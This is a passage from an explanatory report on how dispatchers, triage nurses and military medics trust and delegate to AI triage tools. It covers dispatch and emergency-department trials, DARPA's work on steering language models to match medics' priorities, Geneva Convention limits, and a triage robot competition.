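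If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Total ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. A service with spare vehicles might accept that, but when patients are already waiting, some of the extra responses would delay help for others.

### Ranking patients who are waiting for an ambulance

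The Swedish program had far more influence. It was used for patients who, in a nurse's judgment, needed an ambulance but not urgently. When an ambulance became free and two or more such patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on her screen and pressed a button. In about half of these situations, the program marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing a patient.

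Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, which measures how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. Crews took the readings when they arrived. Because ties counted as correct, choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers working without help were right 62.5% of the time, only slightly better than chance, which shows how hard the task is by telephone.

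Dispatchers chose the model's top-ranked patient in 80.9% of situations when they could see the ranking and in 54.0% when they could not. Seeing the ranking therefore seems to have changed their choice in more than half of the situations where they would otherwise have chosen someone else. They may have been more willing to follow it because they had asked for the comparison themselves and often had no strong opinion of their own.

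They overruled the model in the remaining 19% of situations. Overall, 68.3% of their choices were correct, compared with 72.2% if they had always followed the model. Because the difference comes only from the overruled cases, the model's choice in those cases must have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the dispatchers. The early warning score does not include pain, for example, so a dispatcher who sent the ambulance to a patient in agony with a broken hip could count as wrong. The researchers chose the score partly because they had not trained the model on it directly, but they had weighted the model's four predictions so that the combined result would behave like the score, which probably gave the model an advantage.

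The display showed a red mark when the model's confidence was high and an orange one when it was not. The model's first choice was correct 78.5% of the time with a red mark and 67.4% with an orange one. Yet dispatchers followed the two almost equally often, red marks 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%. Following every red mark and treating the orange ones as they already did would have raised their accuracy to 71.8%, almost all of the improvement the model could offer. A service can therefore improve decisions by getting dispatchers to notice when the model's confidence is high, without needing them to trust it more in general.

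The evidence that the program helped is fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. The main result barely reached statistical significance, and they acknowledge that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could change whether it did. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

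One of the study's flaws suggests that some dispatchers valued the advice. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had run another comparison with the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of the 350, the ranking had been hidden the first time, and some dispatchers were apparently trying again in the hope of seeing it.

Dispatchers and nurses also acted faster with the ranking, taking a median of 96 seconds from comparison to dispatch, compared with 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they do not establish whether the dispatchers and nurses agreed more quickly or discussed the patients less.

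### Triage advice in emergency departments

In the three US departments, software uses a patient's vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict the risk of death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. Within seconds it recommends a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and explains why in a sentence or two. The nurse can choose a different level.

Levin and colleagues use data that Taylor and colleagues first reported in 2025, covering the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool. The share of patients whom nurses put in level 3, the middle category, where waits tend to be longest, fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, while the share in levels 4 and 5 grew. Patients in those levels often go to a fast track that does not need a bed. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of those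 minutes to the tool.

Calculated from these figures, the share of patients in the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Nurses may have stopped over-triaging some patients, or they may have begun to under-triage others. Length of stay cannot show which happened, because a patient whom a nurse wrongly sends to the fast track may also go home sooner. The study had no control group, and several authors work for the group of companies that sells the tool. The economic analysis also does not report how often nurses followed the advice, so it cannot separate the tool's effect on their judgement from other changes in the departments.

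A study at Mount Sinai in New York compared how well nurses and a model predicted, at triage, whether patients would need admission. It covered more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to a summary by epocrates, and combining the two predictions was no better than using the model alone. Nurses are still needed, because predicting admission is only part of triage, but the result suggests that a nurse who overrules such a model's admission prediction needs a specific reason, such as something she can see that isn't in the model's data.

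The most dramatic result comes from a 23-day study in one Istanbul hospital. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) assigned 18,000 patients to AI-supported triage or one of two conventional systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester Triage System, a method common in Europe. It seems unlikely that triage alone had such a large effect, particularly since the study excluded patients with unstable vital signs, who are most at risk from a delay. Boğa also warns against drawing causal conclusions. Nurses received 24 hours of training and had a supervisor available on every shift, which is much more support than most tools get, so some of the improvement, if it is real, may have come from the training and supervision.

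In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues say that how nurses use these tools in their daily work and how the tools affect patients are both poorly defined.

### What users learn from a tool's mistakes

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites two studies in which people who saw an algorithm fail early on became sceptical and relied on it less later. With a program like Copenhagen's, this could happen through bad luck. If 82% of alerts are false, a dispatcher has a 38% chance of seeing at least five false alerts before her first true one. A service could reduce the risk by starting with a higher threshold, so that the first alerts are more often right, and lowering it once staff know the program, but the program would then miss more cardiac arrests in the first months.

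Users also see some mistakes more easily than others. A dispatcher may realise within seconds that an alert is false, because the caller says that the patient is sitting up and talking. If she wrongly dismisses a true alert, the ambulance crew may discover the cardiac arrest, but by then she has moved on to other calls and may not hear about it. A true alert for an arrest she has already recognised seems redundant. Her trust in the program could therefore fall even if it catches arrests that she misses.

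Dispatch centres often do little to correct this. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, found that a lack of feedback made it hard for dispatchers to evaluate their own assessments. High workload and strict limits on response time also kept them from asking for guidance when in doubt. Without feedback, a dispatcher cannot know whether her overrides help. The Swedish program may have kept its influence partly because its mistakes were hard to see. Every patient in the comparison was due an ambulance eventually, and a dispatcher would not normally learn whose vital signs had been worse.

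The obvious remedy is to tell staff how disputed cases ended. A weekly message could list the alerts a dispatcher dismissed and the patients' diagnoses, including the cases where the dispatcher was right. Neither dispatch trial tested this. It would have taken little work in Copenhagen, where there were only 22 missed arrests to report among all the alerts that dispatchers saw.

Wang and Baiocchi point out that clinicians can also change one another's view of a tool, for better or worse, so one memorable failure may reduce trust across a whole shift. In Sweden the dispatcher discussed each choice with the nurses, which made an override a shared decision, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher had to react to an alert in the middle of a call.

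There is much less evidence on managers. The Swedish protocol explicitly allowed dispatchers to depart from the ranking, so the 81% who followed it were not obeying a rule. Neither trial measured whether managers supported someone whose override went wrong. Managers may also have financial reasons to prefer compliance. Under one accounting method, Levin and colleagues estimate that the three US departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million over the 180 days after they adopted the tool, mainly because they treated more patients. A hospital that pressed nurses to accept advice that speeds up the queue could raise compliance without increasing their trust in the tool.

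Researchers still know little about how to win back trust after a serious failure. The committee monitoring the Swedish trial suspected early on that the model was getting worse, and the researchers retrained it in December 2021. They found no lasting decline in its performance, but did not report whether dispatchers had noticed the problem or the retraining. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training for staff who have begun to rely on a tool too much or too little, and showing advice only when it is likely to help.

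### What responders say and what they do

The most detailed recent interviews are with ambulance crews with little experience of such tools. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer services across the United States for *From 911 to Hospital* (2026). The clinicians hoped that AI would improve triage, coordination and training, but worried about legal liability, privacy, unreliable technology, advice that ignores the circumstances, extra work and loss of professional autonomy.

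Hou and colleagues' strongest theme was teamwork. An ambulance crew works quickly because each member knows what is happening, what it means and what the others will need next. The researchers call this situational awareness and warn that AI can weaken it. A paramedic who leaves the monitor to a program may notice a change in the patient later than one who watches it. If the program does not show its reasoning, the paramedic may also be unable to predict what will happen next.

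Hospital staff are divided too, with many welcoming AI and others cautious or even sceptical about its widespread use, according to *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a study of professionals' views.

None of this predicts very well what people do. The Swedish dispatchers followed a program's advice four times out of five and sometimes seem to have broken the trial's protocol to get it, which one would not expect if loss of autonomy were their main concern. By contrast, Blomberg and colleagues cite a review of decision support in emergency departments in which clinicians called the tools useful but seldom used them.

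These comparisons involve different people, countries and jobs, so they cannot show that any individual says one thing and does another. American paramedics may have good reasons to worry about liability that Swedish dispatchers do not share. To test whether people act on the trust they report, researchers would have to question the same staff repeatedly and compare their answers with the program's logs. The logs should record whether the advice was right, since a dispatcher who says she trusts a program less may have learned when to overrule it.

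### Why one-session studies mislead

A study that lasts one session measures how people respond to a tool that is new to them. Wang and Baiocchi separate this from what happens later. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when someone receives an algorithm's help for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before. Their sum is the effect of giving everyone the tool permanently:

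Lasting effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose alerts at first help dispatchers recognise 6 more cardiac arrests in every 100, but months of false alarms reduce that gain to 1 in 100. A one-session study would report only the initial gain of 6. A short study would also lead a service to reject a tool that may slow people down or confuse them at first but become useful once they have learned its weaknesses.

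Long trials do not necessarily solve the problem. Both dispatch trials randomised each call or situation separately, so the same dispatchers worked with the tool about half the time. They had only about half the exposure that they would have had in normal use. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest models, a long trial of this kind measures:

Trial estimate = immediate effect + (share of decisions with advice × habituation effect)

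In the example, the trial would show a gain of 6 − (0.5 × 5) = 3.5 arrests in every 100, although the lasting gain is 1. The models of growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue and gradual learning are deliberately crude, and the researchers invented the numbers rather than fitting them to real users.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour. The laboratory experiments on doctors and nurses described earlier have the same limitation, since most observed each participant over a few cases.

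The Swedish trial found no significant trend over its 46 months in how often dispatchers followed the program. The best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by 2% a month, which, if real and steady, would have taken compliance from about 87% to about 73%. The data are also compatible with no change, so they cannot show whether trust declined. The dispatchers also had little exposure to the ranking, since together they saw it only about 20 times a month.

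In the trial, dispatchers' accuracy when the ranking was hidden did not change over time, so they do not seem to have learned to make better choices from seeing the program's advice.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring habituation directly by randomising staff instead of decisions. Some staff would have the tool throughout, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones in the same month would separate the effect of experience from changes in the patients or the season.

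This design requires a lot of staff. In the researchers' simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least 175 participants to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision if past exposure had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 if the influence was weak. If colleagues affect one another's trust, researchers may have to randomise whole centres, which would require even more staff. Each of the Swedish centres had one ambulance dispatcher on duty at a time.

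A service of that size could still count each month how often its staff follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. It could not tell from the count why their behaviour had changed, but it could notice the change before a patient came to harm.

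## Matching the machine's priorities to the medic's, and whether medics then delegate

Some triage decisions have no agreed right answer. A medic bandaging one soldier may learn that there could be more wounded in the next building. Two experienced medics could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether she should finish the bandage or go and look. She cannot use a machine's error rate to judge whether to leave such a decision to it, because nobody can say what would count as an error.

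DARPA's In the Moment programme tests a different reason to trust a machine, that it decides as the medic would. The call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), sought software that could make such decisions on its own, and excluded approaches that needed a person to approve or supervise them. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

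In one example from the call, soldiers with little medical training would carry software modelled on a group of highly experienced triage experts. In another, software in a combat hospital would match one person, such as the senior surgeon who would probably answer for its decisions. DARPA wanted priorities that could change between missions, because a commander's aims may change during a single incident. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, fix the cars' priorities in advance.

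### Measuring how a medic decides

The programme describes people by their decision-making attributes, measurable tendencies in how someone makes hard choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues use four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
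| Affiliation focus | How far she favours patients with closer ties to her own unit |
| Personal safety | How far she puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far she prefers looking for more patients to treating those she has |

Researchers measure these tendencies by giving the medic a series of multiple-choice dilemmas. This is more promising than asking about her values, because in Van den Bosch and colleagues' experiment the values people reported were unrelated to their decisions.

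One answer reveals little about a person, because people are not perfectly consistent. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) therefore describe each attribute with a probability distribution, which represents how strongly a person usually shows the tendency and how much that varies from case to case. Their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 dilemmas per person for each scenario. They used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next, and smoothed the answers into a curve to fill the gaps.

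They later tried to get more out of each answer by first giving the dilemmas to a larger group. If 60% of people who strongly favour saving the most lives choose a certain option, but only 20% of those who do not, choosing it is good evidence of that tendency. If the figures are 60% and 55%, the choice says almost nothing about the person. (These percentages are invented.)

### Steering a language model

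The next step is to make a language model show the same tendencies. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the model's instructions, without retraining it. In one of its dilemmas, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief is more seriously injured, and the model must choose whom to treat first.

The baseline instructions tell the model to analyse the patients' conditions, reason step by step and rely on established medical knowledge. With these instructions Mistral-7B, a small open model, treats the thief first because he is more badly hurt.

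The researchers then steer the same model towards high "moral desert", an earlier attribute that resembles merit focus. They instruct it to favour patients who were hurt while helping others or who were not to blame, and allow it to withhold resources from people injured during "nefarious activities". Mistral-7B now selects the person who tried to stop the thief for treatment, on the ground of greater moral merit. The instructions for low moral desert allow the model to rank patients by urgency or other factors unrelated to their conduct.

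The instructions for high moral desert nearly specify the answer. The example therefore shows that the model can apply a stated priority to a new case, which is all the programme requires, but not that the model has moral judgement of its own.

The dilemma is one of 62 in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024). The set is built around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and a preference for following protocol. Ravichandran and colleagues measured how often several models chose the option that matched the attribute they were supposed to show.

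| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0% | 75.3% |

The researchers scored each dilemma twice, once for a high level of the attribute and once for a low level, so a model that gives the same answer both times is right half the time. The unsteered models' scores near 50% therefore do not mean that they were guessing. Steering made the models choose the option that fit the target level about three times in four, except for the smaller Llama. Kaleido-XXL, a model designed to judge which values bear on a choice, reached 82.6%.

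Some results for individual attributes are based on very few cases. Only three dilemmas concern following protocol, so Mistral's score of 83.3% on that attribute means five right answers out of six. Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not link steering to any clinical outcome.

Hu and colleagues had improved on plain instructions by asking each question ten times, five times with instructions for a high level of the attribute and five times with instructions for a low level. To steer towards high fairness, the program adds a point to an option each time the high-fairness instructions lead the model to choose it and subtracts a point each time the low-fairness instructions do. This method raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 79.6% to 83.0% for high levels and from 76.1% to 86.4% for low ones. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 48.9% for low levels but fell from 58.3%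 to 46.5% for high ones.

High and low settings represent a moderate preference poorly. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses a number between 0 and 1 for each target. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, which developed the method, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target.

For example, a medic might have a merit focus of 0.9 and an affiliation focus of 0.2. She has to choose between an attacker from another force, whose treatment scores 0.1 on both attributes, and a blameless soldier from her own unit, whose treatment scores 0.9 on both. Using straight-line distance, the options are this far from her profile:

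Attacker: √(0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.81

Soldier: √(0² + 0.7²) = 0.70

The program chooses the soldier because he is blameless, but the choice also favours the medic's own unit, although she gives little weight to favouring it. The calculation does not include the patients' injuries, which affect the choice only if the designers make medical urgency one of the attributes or let it influence the ratings.

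### How well newer models follow a stated priority

Most of the models in these tests are small, and all are old by current standards. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested newer ones on a more ordinary value judgement, namely how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If missing an emergency is R times as bad, a model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds:

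1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is about 17% when R is 5 and about 91% when R is 0.1 (an unnecessary visit is ten times as bad as a missed emergency).

The researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a decision. They compared the answers across many cases to find the value of R that best explained the model's decisions. When nobody specified a priority, this value differed widely between models and changed with how much reasoning a model did. A service that installs a model without setting its priorities therefore gets priorities that nobody chose.

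Stating R usually moved decisions in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the requested values closely even with minimal reasoning. Decisions by Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved the right way but not far enough, especially at extreme values. Those by GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed with reasoning off or at its minimum. A triage service would have to test the exact model and settings it planned to use, because a model can accept an instruction but follow it only in part.

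A model's priorities can also be mistaken for a lack of medical skill. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies in written cases. Yamin and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A change of priorities alone would normally have increased unnecessary referrals too, and the researchers accept that priorities do not explain the whole gap. They also could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

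### Computing the alignment score

In this programme, alignment means how closely a machine's choices match those of a particular person or group. Cohn and colleagues calculated it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let P be the medic's distribution, Q the machine's, and M the average of the two. Then:

Divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

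The sums run over all possible choices. A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

In a simplified case with two options, a medic treats the casualty from her own unit first in 8 dilemmas out of 10. A machine that does so in 7 out of 10 has a divergence from her of about 0.01, and one that does so in only 2 out of 10 has a divergence of 0.28. The second machine has the opposite preference, yet its divergence is still far below 1, so the raw number is hard to interpret without examples like these.

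The choice of measure also affects the results. When Cohn and colleagues used a single number as the target instead of a distribution, alignment scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for machines they had designed to match the target perfectly.

### What the experiments found

To test whether alignment matters, researchers measure a participant's attributes, then show her the decisions of several unnamed medics, some of which are programs steered towards or away from her profile. She rates how much she trusts each one and chooses between them.

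In Cohn and colleagues' trial run with 32 military and civilian clinicians, alignment did not significantly predict trust. For the next study, the team gave participants clearer information about the severity of injuries and used fewer dilemmas. In that study, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for one attribute, the preference for saving the most lives. Results for the other attribute, the preference for patients likely to recover a good quality of life, were weak or inconsistent.

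When the team rescored the same data with its new calibration method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The researchers developed this method after seeing that the old one had failed for one attribute. The new method may well be better, but confirming that would require data from new participants.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot with 263 civilians without medical training. The pilot defined alignment more crudely, by whether the machine made the same choice as the participant in a similar dilemma or the opposite one. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87.

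The pilot also tested explanations. Some participants saw them at once, some could open them with a button, and others got none. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the machine, but the estimated effect of displaying one was larger when they disagreed. Compared with giving no explanation, displaying one multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when the machine disagreed with the participant and by 1.1 when it agreed, though both figures could easily be due to chance.

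The most relevant results come from McVay and colleagues, who recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant saw decisions from an AI aligned with their own profile, a misaligned AI and an unsteered baseline. The steered models matched their targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes and on profiles that combined all four.

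| Study | Participants | Correlation between alignment and trust | Share of variation in trust explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 45 civilians recruited on MTurk | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| Smith and colleagues | 218 civilians recruited on Reddit | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| McVay and colleagues, one attribute | 63 military medical staff | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| McVay and colleagues, several attributes | 64 military medical staff | 0.23 | 5.3% |

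The last column is the square of the correlation. For the military participants, 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05, so alignment explains roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Predicting a medic's trust rating from her alignment score would reduce the typical error by only about 2.5%. DARPA's target for the second phase was much higher. It wanted a correlation of 0.5, measured with a stricter statistic that is normally no higher than the ordinary correlation.

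The results for delegation look far stronger. Participants who had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time. DARPA's call gives the target for this phase as 85% in one place and 80% in another, so the programme met it either way. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025, states the programme's main claim in its title.

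A weak correlation and a lopsided choice can occur together. For example, three medics might rate their trust in the aligned AI and the baseline, respectively, as 5 and 4, 3 and 2, and 2 and 1 on a five-point scale. All three prefer the aligned AI, but the first trusts the baseline more than the other two trust the aligned AI. Ratings vary with how trusting people are in general, whereas a forced choice records only which option each person prefers, however slightly.

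McVay and colleagues also report that each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned AI by 2.75. One more unit would raise a medic's probability of choosing it from 50% to 73%, or from 20% to 41%. They do not state how large a unit is. On the scale from 0 to 1 that DARPA originally envisaged, one unit would be the whole distance from no alignment to perfect alignment. If McVay and colleagues standardised the scores, it would be a much smaller and more common difference.

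The 85% figure also doesn't show whether each medic needs an individually aligned AI. Most medics may have similar priorities, in which case nearly all of them would prefer one well-chosen setting to the baseline. McVay and colleagues found that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline AI was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by showing each medic an AI aligned with a randomly chosen colleague. If medics liked that AI almost as much as one aligned with their own priorities, the military could avoid measuring thousands of medics individually.

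### From written dilemmas to virtual reality and British medics

A profile based on written questions is useful only if it predicts what the medic does at a scene. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where participants could move around and choose their own actions. They report that the written assessments predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged people and how they reacted to a threat. Their summary gives no effect sizes, so the predictions could have been very accurate or barely better than chance.

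Britain tested the approach in October 2025 in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the trials, which used DARPA's equipment and methods. Medics from 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces. Researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, the weight a person gives to quality of life, and the weight they give to the number of lives saved. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic", which was actually an AI whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it.

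Dstl published its account of the trials in March 2026 without results, and Langford reports in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that the analysis was still under way. The trials could be a valuable check on the American findings because they used similar methods with medics from another country's forces.

### A machine that shares the medic's faults

A machine that shares a medic's priorities may still triage badly if it fails to find casualties or detect their injuries. The experiments do not test this, because the machine is given a description of each casualty. DARPA excluded research on sensing from the programme so that poor perception would not obscure the results. At a real scene, the same software might have to rely on robots like Penn's, which recognised severe bleeding only about half the time.

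*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people deciding whether to delegate should weigh how closely the machine shares their values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Delegating every kind of problem would require almost perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in the machine's knowledge. But for a particular kind of problem, a machine with rather different values can still be the better choice if it is more accurate or can do things the person cannot.

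The difference could be large in triage. Suppose that 90 of 100 decisions have a clear medical answer and 10 are dilemmas. One machine gets 70% of the clear decisions right and agrees with the medic on 9 dilemmas, so it makes 27 medical errors and one choice she would reject. Another gets 90% right and agrees with her on 6 dilemmas, so it makes 9 medical errors and four choices she would reject. A medic who saw only the dilemmas would delegate to the first machine.

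A medic may also trust a machine because it shares her bias. If she undervalues older patients without realising it, a machine that gives them too low a priority will seem sensible to her. It will then repeat the bias with every casualty it sorts, and her approval will make the bias look independently confirmed.

The researchers answer that alignment is meant to come on top of competence. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers", and DARPA's call specifies that the people whose decisions serve as the model should already be trusted to make such decisions. This answer works better for the first of DARPA's two examples, in which a group of carefully chosen experts sets the standard for everyone. The experiments on trust, however, matched the machine to each participant's own tendencies, whether or not they were good. The results are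 a reason to expect that medics will like a machine that resembles them, but not that its patients will do better.

### Favouring one's own unit and the Geneva Convention

Two of the four attributes conflict with the law of war if a machine acts on them. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows priority in the order of treatment only for urgent medical reasons. It also requires armed forces to care for the wounded in their power, including enemies, without adverse distinction based on nationality, political opinion or similar criteria.

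A machine with a high affiliation focus could break this rule by treating a lightly wounded comrade before a stranger who is bleeding to death. One with a high merit focus could break it by making a captured attacker wait behind someone less badly wounded. The Convention would not govern an ordinary street robbery, but if the thief were a wounded prisoner of war and the other patient a soldier, the steered model's choice in the ALIGN dilemma would be unlawful and the unsteered model's choice would be correct.

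The British trials included questions about affiliation only where the injuries were comparable. Medical urgency cannot determine who is treated first in those cases, but the medic still has to choose. The question is therefore less troubling when both patients are from the medic's own side, but it is still unlawful to put an enemy soldier second because of his nationality.

Researchers can measure affiliation focus without approving of it, and if they can measure it, they can also set it low. DARPA's call provided for a separate team to advise on policy, law and ethics and to draft a way of certifying such systems. It also required attributes that people could understand, so that someone could choose decision-makers suited to the situation. *From Talk to Triage* argues more broadly for adjustable priorities, on the grounds that no fixed set of universal values suits every user and task.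 It recommends that researchers identify the values relevant to each setting.

That argument is persuasive for search or stay, where experts disagree and neither choice ranks patients by who they are, but much weaker where a legal rule already supplies the answer. A military service could therefore prevent affiliation and merit focus from ever overriding medical need, while letting commanders or medics adjust the attributes the law leaves open. Whether to let a machine put anyone in the expectant category would remain a separate decision.

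If the programme's findings are correct, such limits would make a medic who strongly favours her own unit less willing to delegate to the lawful machine, because she would find it less like herself. The service would have to persuade her to accept the machine on the grounds that it does not share her priorities, whereas the experiments tested whether medics delegate more to a machine that does.

### Choosing without knowing that the decider is an AI

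The experiments hid who had made the decisions. DARPA explained in its call that participants might otherwise react to the kind of decision-maker instead of its choices, and its example design includes a human expert's decisions for comparison. Hiding the source is a sound way to isolate the effect of alignment. The British participants learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI.

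In service, medics would know from the start. Earlier research conflicts, so it is hard to predict how this would change their choices. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine, war and other fields. They also cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI, apparently because a machine without intentions seemed easier to control. People in Van Maanen and colleagues' X-ray experiments wanted more evidence before they accepted advice from an algorithm.

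If knowing about the AI lowers medics' trust in all machines equally, they will still prefer the aligned one to the baseline, and the 85% figure will hardly change. But they may not want to use either. The forced choice did not let participants keep the decision for themselves, so it cannot show how many would have delegated it. Participants also made their choices with no lives at stake.

A follow-up study could tell half the medics in advance that they were judging an AI and let all of them choose to decide for themselves. Smith and colleagues also propose testing alignment in military exercises and emergency drills, and following users over time to see whether they still trust an aligned AI after it makes a mistake.

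## Medics and robots working the same disaster scene

In most experiments on advice and delegation, one person made one decision at a time from a description of the patient. At a disaster scene, several medics and robots work at once. A medic may be packing a wound when a robot sends a report from a cellar that nobody has entered. Whether the report helps her depends on whether she notices it, whether it is still true and whether a colleague is already on the way.

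### The first joint runs in 2025

DARPA first brought medics and robots together at its 2025 event in Georgia, in an exercise separate from the ranked courses. DARPA (2025) describes medics and technology teams identifying casualties together in real time, but gives no scores for the exercise. Only four teams took part, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. One was the university's RoboScout, which worked with US Army medics.

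RoboScout's drones reported the casualties they detected to a phone app called HAIL, where medics could track them. The system's three robot dogs carried speakers and microphones so that they could call out to the medics and pick up their replies. The medics therefore received information both on a screen and by voice while examining people.

Without results, the runs show only that medics and robots could attempt the job together. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, said there were "a million ways for a complex system like this to break". He credited the team's success partly to rehearsals, including a mass-casualty exercise the team ran before the event.

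### The 2026 finals

The finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes two parts. In the first, machines worked alone through four tests, or "gates": locating casualties within 15 minutes, making an initial triage assessment within five, identifying injuries and evacuation priorities, and measuring vital signs. Teams that passed the gates at full autonomy qualified for the second part, in which robots and medics worked together. Smoke, fire and poor light made it hard to see, and some casualties were hidden indoors.

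Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the grand prize went to the winner of the championship round in the joint part of the competition. A team with excellent robots could win smaller prizes at the gates, but it had to work well with medics to win the grand prize.

In one scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market, leaving 54 simulated casualties. According to Violante, some were trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help. Drones can find people in the open but are little use in cellars, so RoboScout used drones to map the open ground and robot dogs to search buildings, cellars and vehicles.

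Fabbretti (2026) reports in *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos ganan 1,5 millones* that RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize. Medics used phones and tablets to see where casualties were, check their vital signs and set priorities. Morty, a program that draws on real trauma cases, estimated each person's priority for evacuation. RoboScout also won recognition for the most accurate vital-sign readings, even though it read the pulse from changes in skin colour, the approach that had failed for the Penn team.

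According to Fabbretti, responders working with the machines found all the simulated casualties, while medics working without them found about half. If these figures come from the tornado scenario, that means 54 people compared with about 27.

The difference is large, but some of it may come from having more searchers. Three robot dogs and several drones can look in many places at once, and three extra firefighters might also have found more people. Fabbretti does not say how many medics worked unaided or how long they had. A fairer test would compare medics helped by robots with medics helped by extra human searchers, in the same scenario and with the same time limit.

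Finding everyone also creates more work for medics. Responders in the British field exercise took 80 to 130 seconds per casualty. At that rate, four responders would need 9 to 15 minutes to sort 27 people and 18 to 29 minutes to sort 54. A woman bleeding in a cellar is better off if she is on the map, but a medic may still reach her too late if she is fortieth on the list. Medics therefore depend more on the machine's ranking when the robots search well.

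Fabbretti reports that the robots also required human supervision for about 40% of their runs. An ambulance service that bought such a system would have to find operators during an emergency, when it is already short of staff.

### How DARPA scored medics and machines together

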